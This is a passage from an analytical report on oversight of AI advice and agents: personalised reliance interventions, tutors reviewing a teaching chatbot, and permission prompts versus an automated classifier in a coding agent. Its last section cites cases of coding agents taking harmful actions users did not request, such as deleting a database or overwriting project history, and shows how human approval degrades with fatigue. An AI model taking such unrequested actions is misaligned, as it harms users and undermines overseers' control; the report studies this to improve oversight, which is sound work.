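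| Dependence on other people's guidance | 4.6 percentage points lower | 0.047 |

A fourth significant result, for rational decision-making, is hard to interpret because its coefficient of −2.351 is too large for a proportion, and the text describes the relationship as positive even though the coefficient is negative.

Surprisingly, students who usually depend on others relied less blindly on the aid, perhaps because they wanted more confirmation. Those who described themselves as intuitive also tended to check more often, though that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

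Chance could explain all four of the significant results that Hidalgo and colleagues report. Testing 28 traits against the five behaviours they defined would take 140 tests, and about seven would pass the 5% threshold even if no trait mattered. They also removed outliers, and describe the study as exploratory and call for larger samples. An employer should not use these traits to decide who gets which interface.

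Experiments have found that people's past behaviour predicts how they will respond to wrong AI advice better than their personality does. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 159 and 316 participants, in which people solved logic puzzles with AI advice. How often a person accepted wrong advice in the first half of the session predicted how often they did so in the second half. Personality was only marginally related to how often people accepted wrong advice.

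The traits linked to overreliance also differed between the two experiments in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). In the first, with 147 people, overreliers were less open to experience and had a lower need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed effortful thinking less. In the second, with 526 people, neither difference was significant, but overreliers were more agreeable and less neurotic. They also scored lower on a test of willingness to consider other opinions, which the first experiment had not included. That last difference was clear enough to be worth testing again, but groupings by personality are not yet stable enough to base a design on.

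### Learning from each person's answers

An algorithm can skip the questionnaire and learn while the person works. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a system called Modiste that begins with no information about the user. For each case, it works as follows:

1. It estimates how likely this person is to make a mistake with each available form of support, such as no help, an AI prediction or the opinions of several experts. All estimates start at 50%.
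2. It chooses the form with the lowest value of estimated error minus an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for forms that it has tried less often on similar cases.
3. The person decides and then learns whether the decision was correct and, if there was support, whether that was correct too.
4. The system adds the result to the person's record and updates its estimates.

In the more successful version, the estimate is the person's error rate on the most similar past cases in which they had the same form of support.

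The exploration bonus keeps the system from settling on one option too early. Suppose a person has a 20% error rate over many mathematics questions without help and a 25% error rate over a few questions with AI. Subtracting bonuses of 2 and 10 percentage points gives scores of 18% and 15%, and the system picks the lower score, so it tries AI again. If AI continues to do worse as the evidence grows, its bonus shrinks and the system stops offering it. The drawback is that the person has a higher expected chance of error on the extra question.

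Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on 80 crowdworkers, not professionals. Thirty classified 100 images of animals, with five people in each version of the experiment. The researchers corrupted some kinds of image so that each form of support worked for some animals and failed for others. In the last ten trials, people using the better version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than people with any fixed form of support. They also did better than people who followed a common policy, which the researchers made by majority vote among ten earlier users' learned policies.

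The other 50 participants answered 60 exam questions on computer science, foreign policy, biology and elementary mathematics, with ten people in each version. The AI help came from an early GPT-3.5 language model that was weak at mathematics. Modiste users did better than people without help, but no better than people who always saw the model's answer.

The image task is weak evidence for personalisation because the corruption affected everyone. A single policy for everyone, built from more data, could have learned which animals each form of support worked well for. The exam questions are a fairer test of natural differences between people, and on those questions personalisation only matched the simplest fixed policy.

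The number of decisions helps explain the contrast. With four topics and two forms of support, 60 questions provide an average of 7.5 answers for each combination. If the true error rate is 30%, an estimate from 7.5 answers is typically off by about 17 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a corrupted image category but not a modest difference between two forms of support. Modiste shares some information between similar cases, but this adds little evidence when there are so few answers.

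It also needs to be given the right answer immediately, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, but a radiologist may not learn for months whether a faint shadow was a tumour.

### Learning from previous users

Another way to get enough data is to pool it across people. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used decisions from 142 people to work out what later users should see. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. They received no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

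The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value Q of giving help a in situation s. After each decision it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α controls the size of the update, r is the reward, and γ is the weight given to the best value available in the next situation, s′. The reward is

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 for a correct answer now, and d is 1 for a correct answer to a later test question without help. To optimise immediate accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set λ and γ to zero. The update then becomes Q ← Q + α(p − Q), which moves the estimate towards the share of correct answers that people gave in that situation with that kind of help. To optimise learning, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

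A situation combined five facts: whether the person's need for cognition was high or low, which of four concepts the question tested, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on that concept, and how well they had done at the start. That makes 64 situations and, with four kinds of help, 256 combinations. The 142 people each made 24 decisions in the relevant parts of the study, which gives about 13 decisions per combination. Pooling data across people lets the system help a newcomer immediately, but because the system personalises by category, it cannot respond to an individual who is unusual for their category.

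Two experiments with 316 and 964 online participants, again not professionals, tested the resulting policies. People with the accuracy policy made significantly more correct decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, those with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone. In the second, those with a low need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73.3% for the AI.

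Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, presents this result as a case for AI that adjusts to each user, but the accuracy policy worked mainly by hiding the AI's advice when it was wrong. It could do this because Buçinca and colleagues used the answer key in place of the AI's uncertainty, a simplification they call unrealistic. Since there were only two options, software with the same information could have picked the other option whenever the AI was wrong and been right every time. The comparison with the AI's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a person and a real AI would work together.

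Need for cognition contributed little to the accuracy policy. When the researchers randomly reassigned people to the high and low groups, the two groups' policies differed by more than they did in the real data in 10% of the shuffled datasets. The experiments did not include an accuracy policy that ignored need for cognition, so they cannot show whether personalising by that trait helped.

Need for cognition had a clearer effect on the policy for learning, which gave people low in this trait more explanations without recommendations. In the first experiment, that group learned more than people with the accuracy policy. In the second, which had fewer practice questions and more test questions, no policy produced significantly more learning than the others. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may have had too little practice to learn.

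Need for cognition did predict how often participants chose to see the AI's advice. When they could reveal it with a button, those with a high need for cognition pressed it 52% of the time and those with a low need pressed it 21% of the time. An optional feature can therefore go unused by many of the people who have access to it.

### Sorting people with two seeded errors

Swaroop and colleagues instead personalised the advice according to people's behaviour. Their online participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by solving logic puzzles under time pressure. The researchers deliberately made the AI's recommendation wrong in some puzzles, and classed participants who accepted enough of these wrong recommendations as overreliers.

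In the first experiment, two probes classified people with 92% accuracy. The best probes were easy puzzles that showed the AI's recommendation only after people had given their own answer. Accepting a wrong recommendation at that point is strong evidence of overreliance, because the person has already worked on the puzzle and could have solved it.

Two probes can be enough if people fall into two extreme groups, even though the earlier catch-rate example used 15 seeded errors. Suppose half of all people accept 90% of wrong recommendations and the other half accept 10%. Then T is 0.4² = 0.16 and S is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so even one probe is better than assuming that everyone is average. Two probes, with a coin toss when the results disagree, would put 90% of people in the right group.

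The reported 92% probably makes the probes look somewhat more predictive than they are. The overreliance rate they had to predict came from the first half of the session and appears to have included the probes themselves. Sorting people into two groups is also easier than estimating how much each person overrelies, which a finer adjustment would require.

In the second experiment, 526 people saw a random mix of help until the second probe, about six minutes into a 20-minute session. Those in the personalised condition then received the policy for their group:

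- **Overreliers** saw the AI's recommendation at the start of a puzzle when the AI was certain, and nothing when it was uncertain.
- **Other participants** saw the recommendation at the start of nearly every puzzle. On easy puzzles where the AI was certain, they saw it only after giving their own answer.

As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, "uncertain" meant that the AI was wrong. The other conditions deliberately swapped the two policies, always showed the recommendation first, or chose the help at random. The table gives people's average scores relative to the AI's own score, in percentage points:

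| Policy after the probes | Overreliers | Other participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Policies swapped | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Recommendation always first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any of the other three. The remaining participants did about equally well with all four policies, and there was no significant gain overall.

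In the swapped condition, the more careful participants received the overreliers' policy and scored 8 points above the AI. If everyone had received that policy, the overreliers would have scored 3 points above the AI, and the overall average would have been about 6, slightly better than the 4 points achieved by personalising. Swaroop and colleagues do not make this comparison. The more careful participants were also about 11 seconds faster per puzzle with the overreliers' policy than with the one designed for them (39.8 seconds compared with 50.6), and they rated it as more helpful.

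The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. In the smaller first experiment, the careful participants scored slightly, but not significantly, worse with the overreliers' policy. Neither experiment found a significant accuracy gain from giving careful participants a separate policy. A standardised rule that hides doubtful advice from everyone may have been enough, with no need to test people first. Such a rule depends on a reliable estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong, as did the personalised policy for overreliers.

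Personalising the help may even have changed the behaviour it relied on. In the second half of the second experiment's session, careful participants with the personalised policy accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 18% for those who saw random help throughout. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the personalised group had not had time to learn to verify the AI's advice before the policy changed. A system that labels someone careful after six minutes and then shows them a recommendation on almost every case may give them a reason to stop checking, and it would have to keep testing them to detect the change.

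### Preference and performance

Tailoring advice to what people like can increase overreliance along with satisfaction if people enjoy confident advice that saves them work. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its wrong suggestions, although this link was only marginal among those with a high need for cognition. An algorithm rewarded for good ratings could therefore learn to encourage overreliance.

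People's impressions can also change without a change in their performance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, though the label did not affect their accuracy or reliance. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with some policies than with others, but their test results did not differ significantly.

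The obvious approach is to reward the algorithm for correct decisions, as Bhatt, Buçinca and Swaroop and their colleagues all did. Users' ratings can still be useful as a secondary measure, because a poor rating may show that advice is slow or confusing even when the final answers are good. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, the careful participants gave their highest helpfulness rating to the policy that let them work fastest without a significant loss of accuracy.

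Overreliance alone would also be a poor target, because a system could eliminate it by never giving advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which studies how to adapt help as a user's trust changes, therefore measures both overreliance and underreliance. Among decisions where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers the person then adopts, and underreliance is the share of correct ones the person rejects.

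These measures are a weak basis for setting one person's interface because they rest on so few decisions, though they may be enough to compare groups. Each participant made 30 decisions, and in two of the three task settings the AI was right 71% of the time. Participants in those settings therefore got about nine wrong answers each from the AI, and fewer remain after removing those that matched the person's own first answer.

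A designer may also have to choose between helping users make accurate decisions now and helping them build skill for later. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also accepted more wrong advice. A teaching hospital might tolerate those errors on practice cases, but they would be hard to justify with real patients, whoever receives the advice.

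### Withholding advice from some staff

Tailoring becomes harder to defend when some doctors lose access to the AI. Two patients with the same X-ray could get different care depending on who was on duty. A doctor without the tool may work more slowly, look less capable and have no chance to learn how to use it. The hospital could also face questions about liability. If a doctor missed a tumour that the AI had found, the hospital would have to explain why it withheld the warning. It would also have to explain why it gave the tool to a doctor it knew relied on it too much, if that doctor followed wrong advice.

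Giving everyone the same tool is not automatically fair either. Half of Yu and colleagues' radiologists became less accurate on average with AI, and their patients would be worse off under equal access. That is a serious argument for addressing individual differences, but it does not show that a hospital can correctly identify the doctors affected. Even a test with 92% accuracy would put 8 in every 100 doctors in the wrong group. Whether an employer may lawfully sort staff this way is a separate question, to be considered with the requirements of the EU AI Act.

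Designers can avoid most of these problems by changing how the advice appears while leaving everyone's access intact. A tool can hide doubtful recommendations from all users under the same rule. It can also prompt a doctor who tends to overrely on AI to give an opinion before it shows the AI's answer, so that the doctor still sees every warning. Getting the doctor's opinion first usually takes longer, and Swaroop and colleagues note in their earlier study that experts may pay less attention to advice after working through the case themselves. A button that reveals the advice also preserves access, but people who seldom press it would mostly work without AI.

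Whatever rule an AI tool uses to tailor its advice, it should record what each doctor saw and when. Otherwise, nobody investigating a missed diagnosis can tell whether the doctor rejected the AI's warning or never received it.

Testing doctors with seeded errors is also harder than testing crowdworkers. Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors will know when a patient is fake. Planting wrong advice on a real patient's scan could cause the mistake the test is meant to prevent. Using old scans with known outcomes avoids that danger, but doctors who know they are being tested may check the AI more carefully than on an ordinary shift.

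## Tutors who reviewed a teaching chatbot with adjustable tools

People took part in the experiments on AI advice for minutes or hours, mostly online. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors at a German university for three months while they oversaw a teaching chatbot as part of their ordinary job. In week 9 the researchers changed the review screen, partly to give each tutor more choice over what to read and when.

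### The review screen before and after

The 159 students of a statistics course discussed weekly exercises with the chatbot. The tutors, who were advanced students, taught weekly sessions and graded homework. Each also had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for undesirable behaviour by the chatbot and write feedback on how it should have behaved. The original screen showed a conversation next to instructions for entering this feedback.

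The tutors read conversations after they ended, so they could not stop a bad answer from reaching a student. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first, so it did not go straight to the chatbot.

The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after weeks 6 and 12, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In the first workshop, tutors described the task as tiring and boring, and most did not know whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers then made six changes:

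| Change | What it did | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors build their own pool of conversations, for example by chat length or average message length | Each tutor |
| Save for later | Let tutors mark a conversation and return to it | Each tutor |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation with a comment on a common page | Same page for all |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who could not reply | Same channel for all |
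| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on the feedback they had written | Same channel for all |
| New chatbot instructions | Told the chatbot to explain context briefly and give less away in its hints, as tutors had asked | Same chatbot for all |

Only the filter and the save function made the interface more adjustable. Both extended a freedom the tutors already had, since they could skip most conversations from the start. The tutors rated their autonomy highly throughout.

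### What the tutors valued

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating. The tutors said little about saving conversations for later, though one saved cases to discuss with colleagues. Peer sharing was also popular, and some tutors had already been swapping anonymised conversations through private channels.

Ratings of stimulation became more spread out after the changes. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. Between weeks 5 and 9, they had risen for only one tutor.

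The rise in mastery does not show that tutors got better at finding errors, because the questionnaire measured whether they had clear goals, received feedback from others and could tell from the task how well they were doing. Tutors with an inbox full of feedback will, almost by definition, report receiving more of it.

In the final workshop, all eight tutors were still unsure what their work achieved. The researchers had updated the chatbot's instructions only once, and one tutor complained that feedback did not continuously improve the answers. Tutors also asked for a shared goal. One tutor had noticed that they treated something as a problem in one chat and took the opposite view in another.

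The researchers argue that a screen can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but that someone in charge has to set the standard. This limits how far oversight can be tailored to each tutor. Tutors can choose different conversations to review without interfering with each other's work, but if they apply different standards, the chatbot's designers receive contradictory feedback.

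### What a wider spread of ratings can show

Let X be a tutor's rating before the changes and D the amount by which it then moves. The variance of the new ratings is

Var(X + D) = Var(X) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(X, D)

If the new screen raises every rating by the same amount, the average goes up, but the last two terms are zero and the spread stays the same. A wider spread therefore means that ratings moved by different amounts. Suppose all eight tutors start at 3 on a five-point scale, then four move up to 4 and the other four move down to 2. The average is still 3, so anyone looking only at the average would miss the change.

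The researchers take the wider spread as a hint that the interface made up for the dullness of the task for some tutors but not others. A filter could well have this effect because each tutor chooses how to use it. For stimulation, tutors rated how much thinking, open-ended problem-solving and variety of skills the task required. A tutor who filters for puzzling conversations might give higher ratings than one who filters for short chats to finish quickly, even if both like the filter.

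Eight people are too few to establish this. D also includes chance variation, such as someone having a bad day when they filled in the questionnaire. With two separate groups of eight, the standard deviation would have to more than double for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The same eight people answered both times, which changes the calculation somewhat, but the researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

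The study also had no control group. The tutors were students with their own courses, and the end of term may have put more pressure on some than on others. Because all six changes came at once, the ratings cannot show which of them mattered. The tutors linked the filter to stimulation in their comments, but they had used the new screen for only about three weeks, so some of its appeal may have been novelty.

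A better trial would change only the filter. Half the tutors would have it in the first part of the term and the other half in the second, and everyone would rate the task several times in each part. Repeated ratings would help separate lasting differences between tutors from week-to-week changes.

### Why reviewers choose different cases

The team's earlier workshops, in which twelve graders checked an AI system's marks, give some idea of which needs differ. One group told Faas and colleagues that the wish for a social connection with the AI, and what satisfies it, varies from person to person. That group drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers, and another added a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance. Two groups kept progress bars, while a third tried one and removed it. Each group had three people, so these differences may reflect one persuasive member.

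All four groups wanted to sort or filter the answers, but individuals looked for different things. One grader concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. This approach mainly catches marks that are too generous. Another grader in the same group looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, which catches marks that are too harsh, and enjoyed the task more. Others checked whatever was easiest or most fun. A reviewer's motivation can therefore affect which errors they find, as well as how carefully they look.

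Taking the choice away could harm motivation, which effective oversight partly depends on. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone and choose an action when it got into trouble. An AI system left one, two, four or all six actions available. People with only one action made more accurate decisions, because that action was always correct, but they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. These effects grew over the session.

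Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, though doing well may make people feel in control. People with only one available action felt less autonomy and meaning than those with two or more, which suggests that even limited choice may help. However, the experiment concerned choice between actions, and reviewers may feel differently about choosing cases.

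### Conversations nobody picks

The study of the tutors did not measure the coverage or accuracy of their reviews. It does not report which filters they used, which kinds of conversation they left unread or what share of the chatbot's errors they caught. It examined the quality of the work, so the tutors' approval is only weak evidence that the filter improved oversight.

Eight tutors each reviewing the required minimum of five conversations a week would read 480 over twelve weeks. The students produced 2,493 interactions. If each interaction was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one, the tutors would read about 19% of them, and how they chose conversations would determine which ones went unread.

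People who can choose their own tasks tend to favour certain kinds. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018) analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses and found that doctors who departed from the order of their queue favoured similar cases and those they expected to finish quickly. Reordering the queue made them less productive, especially when they picked the quickest cases, partly because choosing takes time. The doctors lost time by postponing scans, but a tutor who skips a conversation may never read it.

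Academic conferences are a closer equivalent, since reviewers can bid on the papers they would like to read. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that 278 papers at a large AI conference received at most two positive bids, and 816 received at most five. Organisers can still assign reviewers to unpopular papers, but nobody does this for unpopular conversations if tutors choose everything they review.

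Filtering by length is a particular concern because some tutors complained that conversations were too long. They might choose to review only short ones, but long ones may contain more failures. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and found average teaching failure rates of 17.7% in single exchanges and 77.8% in longer dialogues. The researchers wrote the longer dialogues to push the models step by step towards bad teaching, so the difference would probably be smaller with ordinary students.

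*MMTutorBench* (2025) similarly found that GPT-5 became more likely to give away the answer in later turns. The tutors had asked for hints that revealed less, so this failure probably mattered in their course too.

Reading every message avoids the coverage problem but takes far more work. In the trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), 17 human tutors checked all 3,617 of an AI tutor's draft messages before students saw them. They approved 76.4% unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. A later review of the messages they had edited or rewritten found five factual errors. That review could not show how many errors the tutors had approved, so it is unclear how accurate their checking was, even though they read every message.

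### A random quota alongside free choice

A simple remedy is to let tutors choose some conversations and have the system draw the rest at random. One tutor had already asked to either search for specific chats or browse the ones provided. Every tutor would have the same quota, and none could swap an assigned conversation for a more appealing one, since their preferences would then affect the sample again.

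If a kind of conversation makes up a share q of the total, the chance that n random reviews include at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For eight tutors over twelve weeks, this gives:

| Random conversations per tutor each week | Total over the course | Chance of reading a kind that makes up 1% | Chance of reading a kind that makes up 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 62% | 86% |
| 2 | 192 | 85% | 98% |
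| 3 | 288 | 94% | 99.7% |

Picking two of each tutor's five conversations at random would be a reasonable start. Somebody would then probably read even fairly rare kinds of conversation, and tutors would still have three others. But one example may not be enough to recognise a problem, and random sampling finds few examples of anything rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a project that oversampled AI transcripts flagged by software and still struggled to find 100 confirmed violations.

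One of the three remaining conversations could therefore come from a targeted list. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling across different lengths and oversampling rare but critical cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. For the teaching chatbot, the list could include long chats and exercises that few tutors had looked at. The other two conversations would be a free choice.

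The system should record how it selected each conversation, because tutors can estimate how common a problem is only from the randomly selected ones. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a test built from real chatbot conversations, only 40 of the 1,169 usable messages in the proportional sample required the chatbot to remember something from earlier. The researchers added 364 more such messages to study them in detail, but calculated rates from the proportional sample alone. Similarly, if tutors search for chats in which the bot gives answers away, the share they find is a poor estimate of how often this happens across the whole course.

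An interface can also gently steer what tutors choose to review. Rozencweig and Mattei (2023), in *Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment*, tested changes to how reviewers bid for papers, including the order of the list and information about demand. Their results suggest that such simple changes may spread bids more evenly. A review screen could list the least-read kinds of conversation first and show how many tutors had already opened each one.

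Random conversations could also help with the missing standard. If tutors worked in pairs and one of the two random conversations each receives weekly were the same for both, the teaching team could see where they disagree and settle what the chatbot should do. This would reduce the number of different random conversations from 192 to 144, and the chance of reading a kind that makes up 1% of all conversations from 85% to 76%.

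None of this measures whether tutors notice errors, which would require seeding conversations with errors on purpose. This is safer here than in a hospital, because tutors review finished conversations and an invented one affects no student. One seeded error per tutor every two weeks would give 48 over the course. If tutors caught 80% on average, as in the earlier example, the estimate of the group's catch rate would typically be off by about 6 percentage points, but six errors per tutor would be too few to judge individuals. The seeded errors would also have to be clear, such as a wrong formula, until the teaching team agreed how much help a good hint should give.

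## Permission prompts in coding agents

Unlike the tutors, who read the chatbot's conversations after they had ended, people who use a coding agent often have to decide whether to allow an action before it happens. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and acts on the user's computer by editing files, running commands and installing packages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code, so checking the code is not enough. For example, an agent can delete a database while writing a correct program.

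The usual safeguard in coding agents is a permission prompt, which shows the user a proposed action and waits for them to approve or refuse it. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people answer these prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of the prompts with an automated check.

### What users can change

In Claude Code's manual mode, a prompt shows the agent's proposed command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The user can approve it once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse. Some prompts also have an option to switch to the automated check. Users can attach a comment to most answers, so when they refuse a command they can tell the agent what to do instead. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt.

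If a user chooses not to be asked again about a command, the software saves a rule that applies in later sessions on the same project. Users can also write their own rules to allow an action, always ask about it or deny it. The software looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule.

The permission mode determines what happens when no rule applies. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes these main options:

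- **Manual mode** asks before most file edits, commands and network access.
- **Edit mode** accepts changes to the project's files but still asks about most other commands.
- **Plan mode** has the agent investigate and propose a plan, which the user approves or sends back before any editing starts.
- **Auto mode** has a second AI model, called the classifier, review actions in the user's place.
- **Bypass mode** turns almost all prompts off. Anthropic recommends it only where the agent cannot cause damage.

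### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

The 97% figure alone cannot show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of proposed actions if one in a hundred were harmful. Reviewing a plan is also a different kind of decision. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and sending it back wastes little work because the agent has not built anything yet.

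The settings people choose are better evidence that they want fewer interruptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, but does not specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

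Users who want fewer permission prompts may not have thought that preference through. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts, became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when short of time. This is approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

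Fatigue is a problem for adaptive interfaces that learn from past answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes earlier systems that reduce prompts by predicting what the user will choose. If a tired developer has approved 40 commands without reading them, such a system may learn to stop asking about the commands the developer no longer checks.

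### Oversight after hundreds of sessions

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of this change. New users let the agent work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does before it hands back to the user.)

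Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. The two groups may also differ in more than experience, since people who dislike autonomous agents may stop using the tool long before their 750th session.

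Users seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Interrupting works well when an agent is gradually building the wrong thing, but it is a poor defence against a command that deletes files in a second, especially if the user isn't watching.

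A designer could personalise the interface by experience, for example by showing experienced users fewer prompts. The designer would need to know how many harmful actions these users miss, which Anthropic's figures do not include. The figures cover what experienced users choose to do and how often they step in.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

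The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
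| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to fail on the same cases.

The table also suggests why auto mode blocks dangerous actions instead of asking the user about them. If the check had passed the 937 flagged commands to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137. People might read prompts more carefully if they were rare, but the study did not test that.

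Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could easily cause this. But if the researchers did not randomise when the planted command appeared, part of the drop could come from people who click quickly and therefore see more prompts.

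### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. Some may have approved a dangerous command because they assumed nothing bad could happen. Anthropic gives no figure for how often testers refused safe commands. A full comparison would need one, because a check that blocks every command would also catch all the dangerous ones.

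Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came partly from actions that employees had refused, so they cannot show whether people or auto mode's classifier does better.

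In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not have meant it to overwrite the project's history. People have an advantage in such unclear cases of consent because they know what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it from their messages. A test with "clearly dangerous" commands would tend to miss this advantage.

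Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These sessions are closer to ordinary work, but users chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower its percentage even if it were no safer.

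The exact gap between people and auto mode is therefore uncertain, but the finding that auto mode catches more dangerous commands is more credible. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of what auto mode caught in the study.

### A careful few, or everyone occasionally careful

A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that about 14% of testers always catch a dangerous command and the rest never do, or that every tester has a 13.6% chance of catching one. The results would look the same in both cases because each tester saw only one planted command.

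By the variance rule, tailoring the safeguard to each user helps only if the same people are careful each time. If so, a company could let those few people review actions by hand and give everyone else the automated check. Otherwise, all users need the same safeguard.

A second planted command would separate the two. If c is the average catch rate and T is the between-person variance, and if a tester's two results are otherwise independent, the share of testers who catch both commands is

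c² + T

If all testers are identical, T is zero and the share is 0.136², or 1.8%, about 19 of 1,053 people. If a few careful testers catch everything and the rest catch nothing, the share is 13.6%, or 143 people. A share between these two would indicate how much testers differ.

Even one command per tester sets a limit on how many could match the automated check. Suppose a share x of testers catch at least 89% of dangerous commands. Even if everyone else catches nothing, the average must be at least 0.89x, so

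x ≤ 0.136 / 0.89 ≈ 0.15

Apart from sampling error, at most about 15% of the testers could have been as reliable as auto mode under the study's conditions. Its automated check is therefore the better default for at least about 85% of them, however much they differ.

Identifying the exceptions would take a lot of testing. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a developer does better than the check, a company would need to see them catch about 26 planted commands without a miss, because a developer whose true catch rate is 89% has about a 5% chance of doing that (0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.05). The company would have to spread the commands over many sessions, or the developer would start looking for them.

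The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% also counts against the idea that the same few careful people always catch the command. If they did, and the timing was random, the rate would not depend on how many prompts came before. If fatigue is the cause, someone who reviews carefully in the morning may be careless by the afternoon, and a permanent personal setting would be wrong for part of every day.

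### A shared default with limits on personal settings

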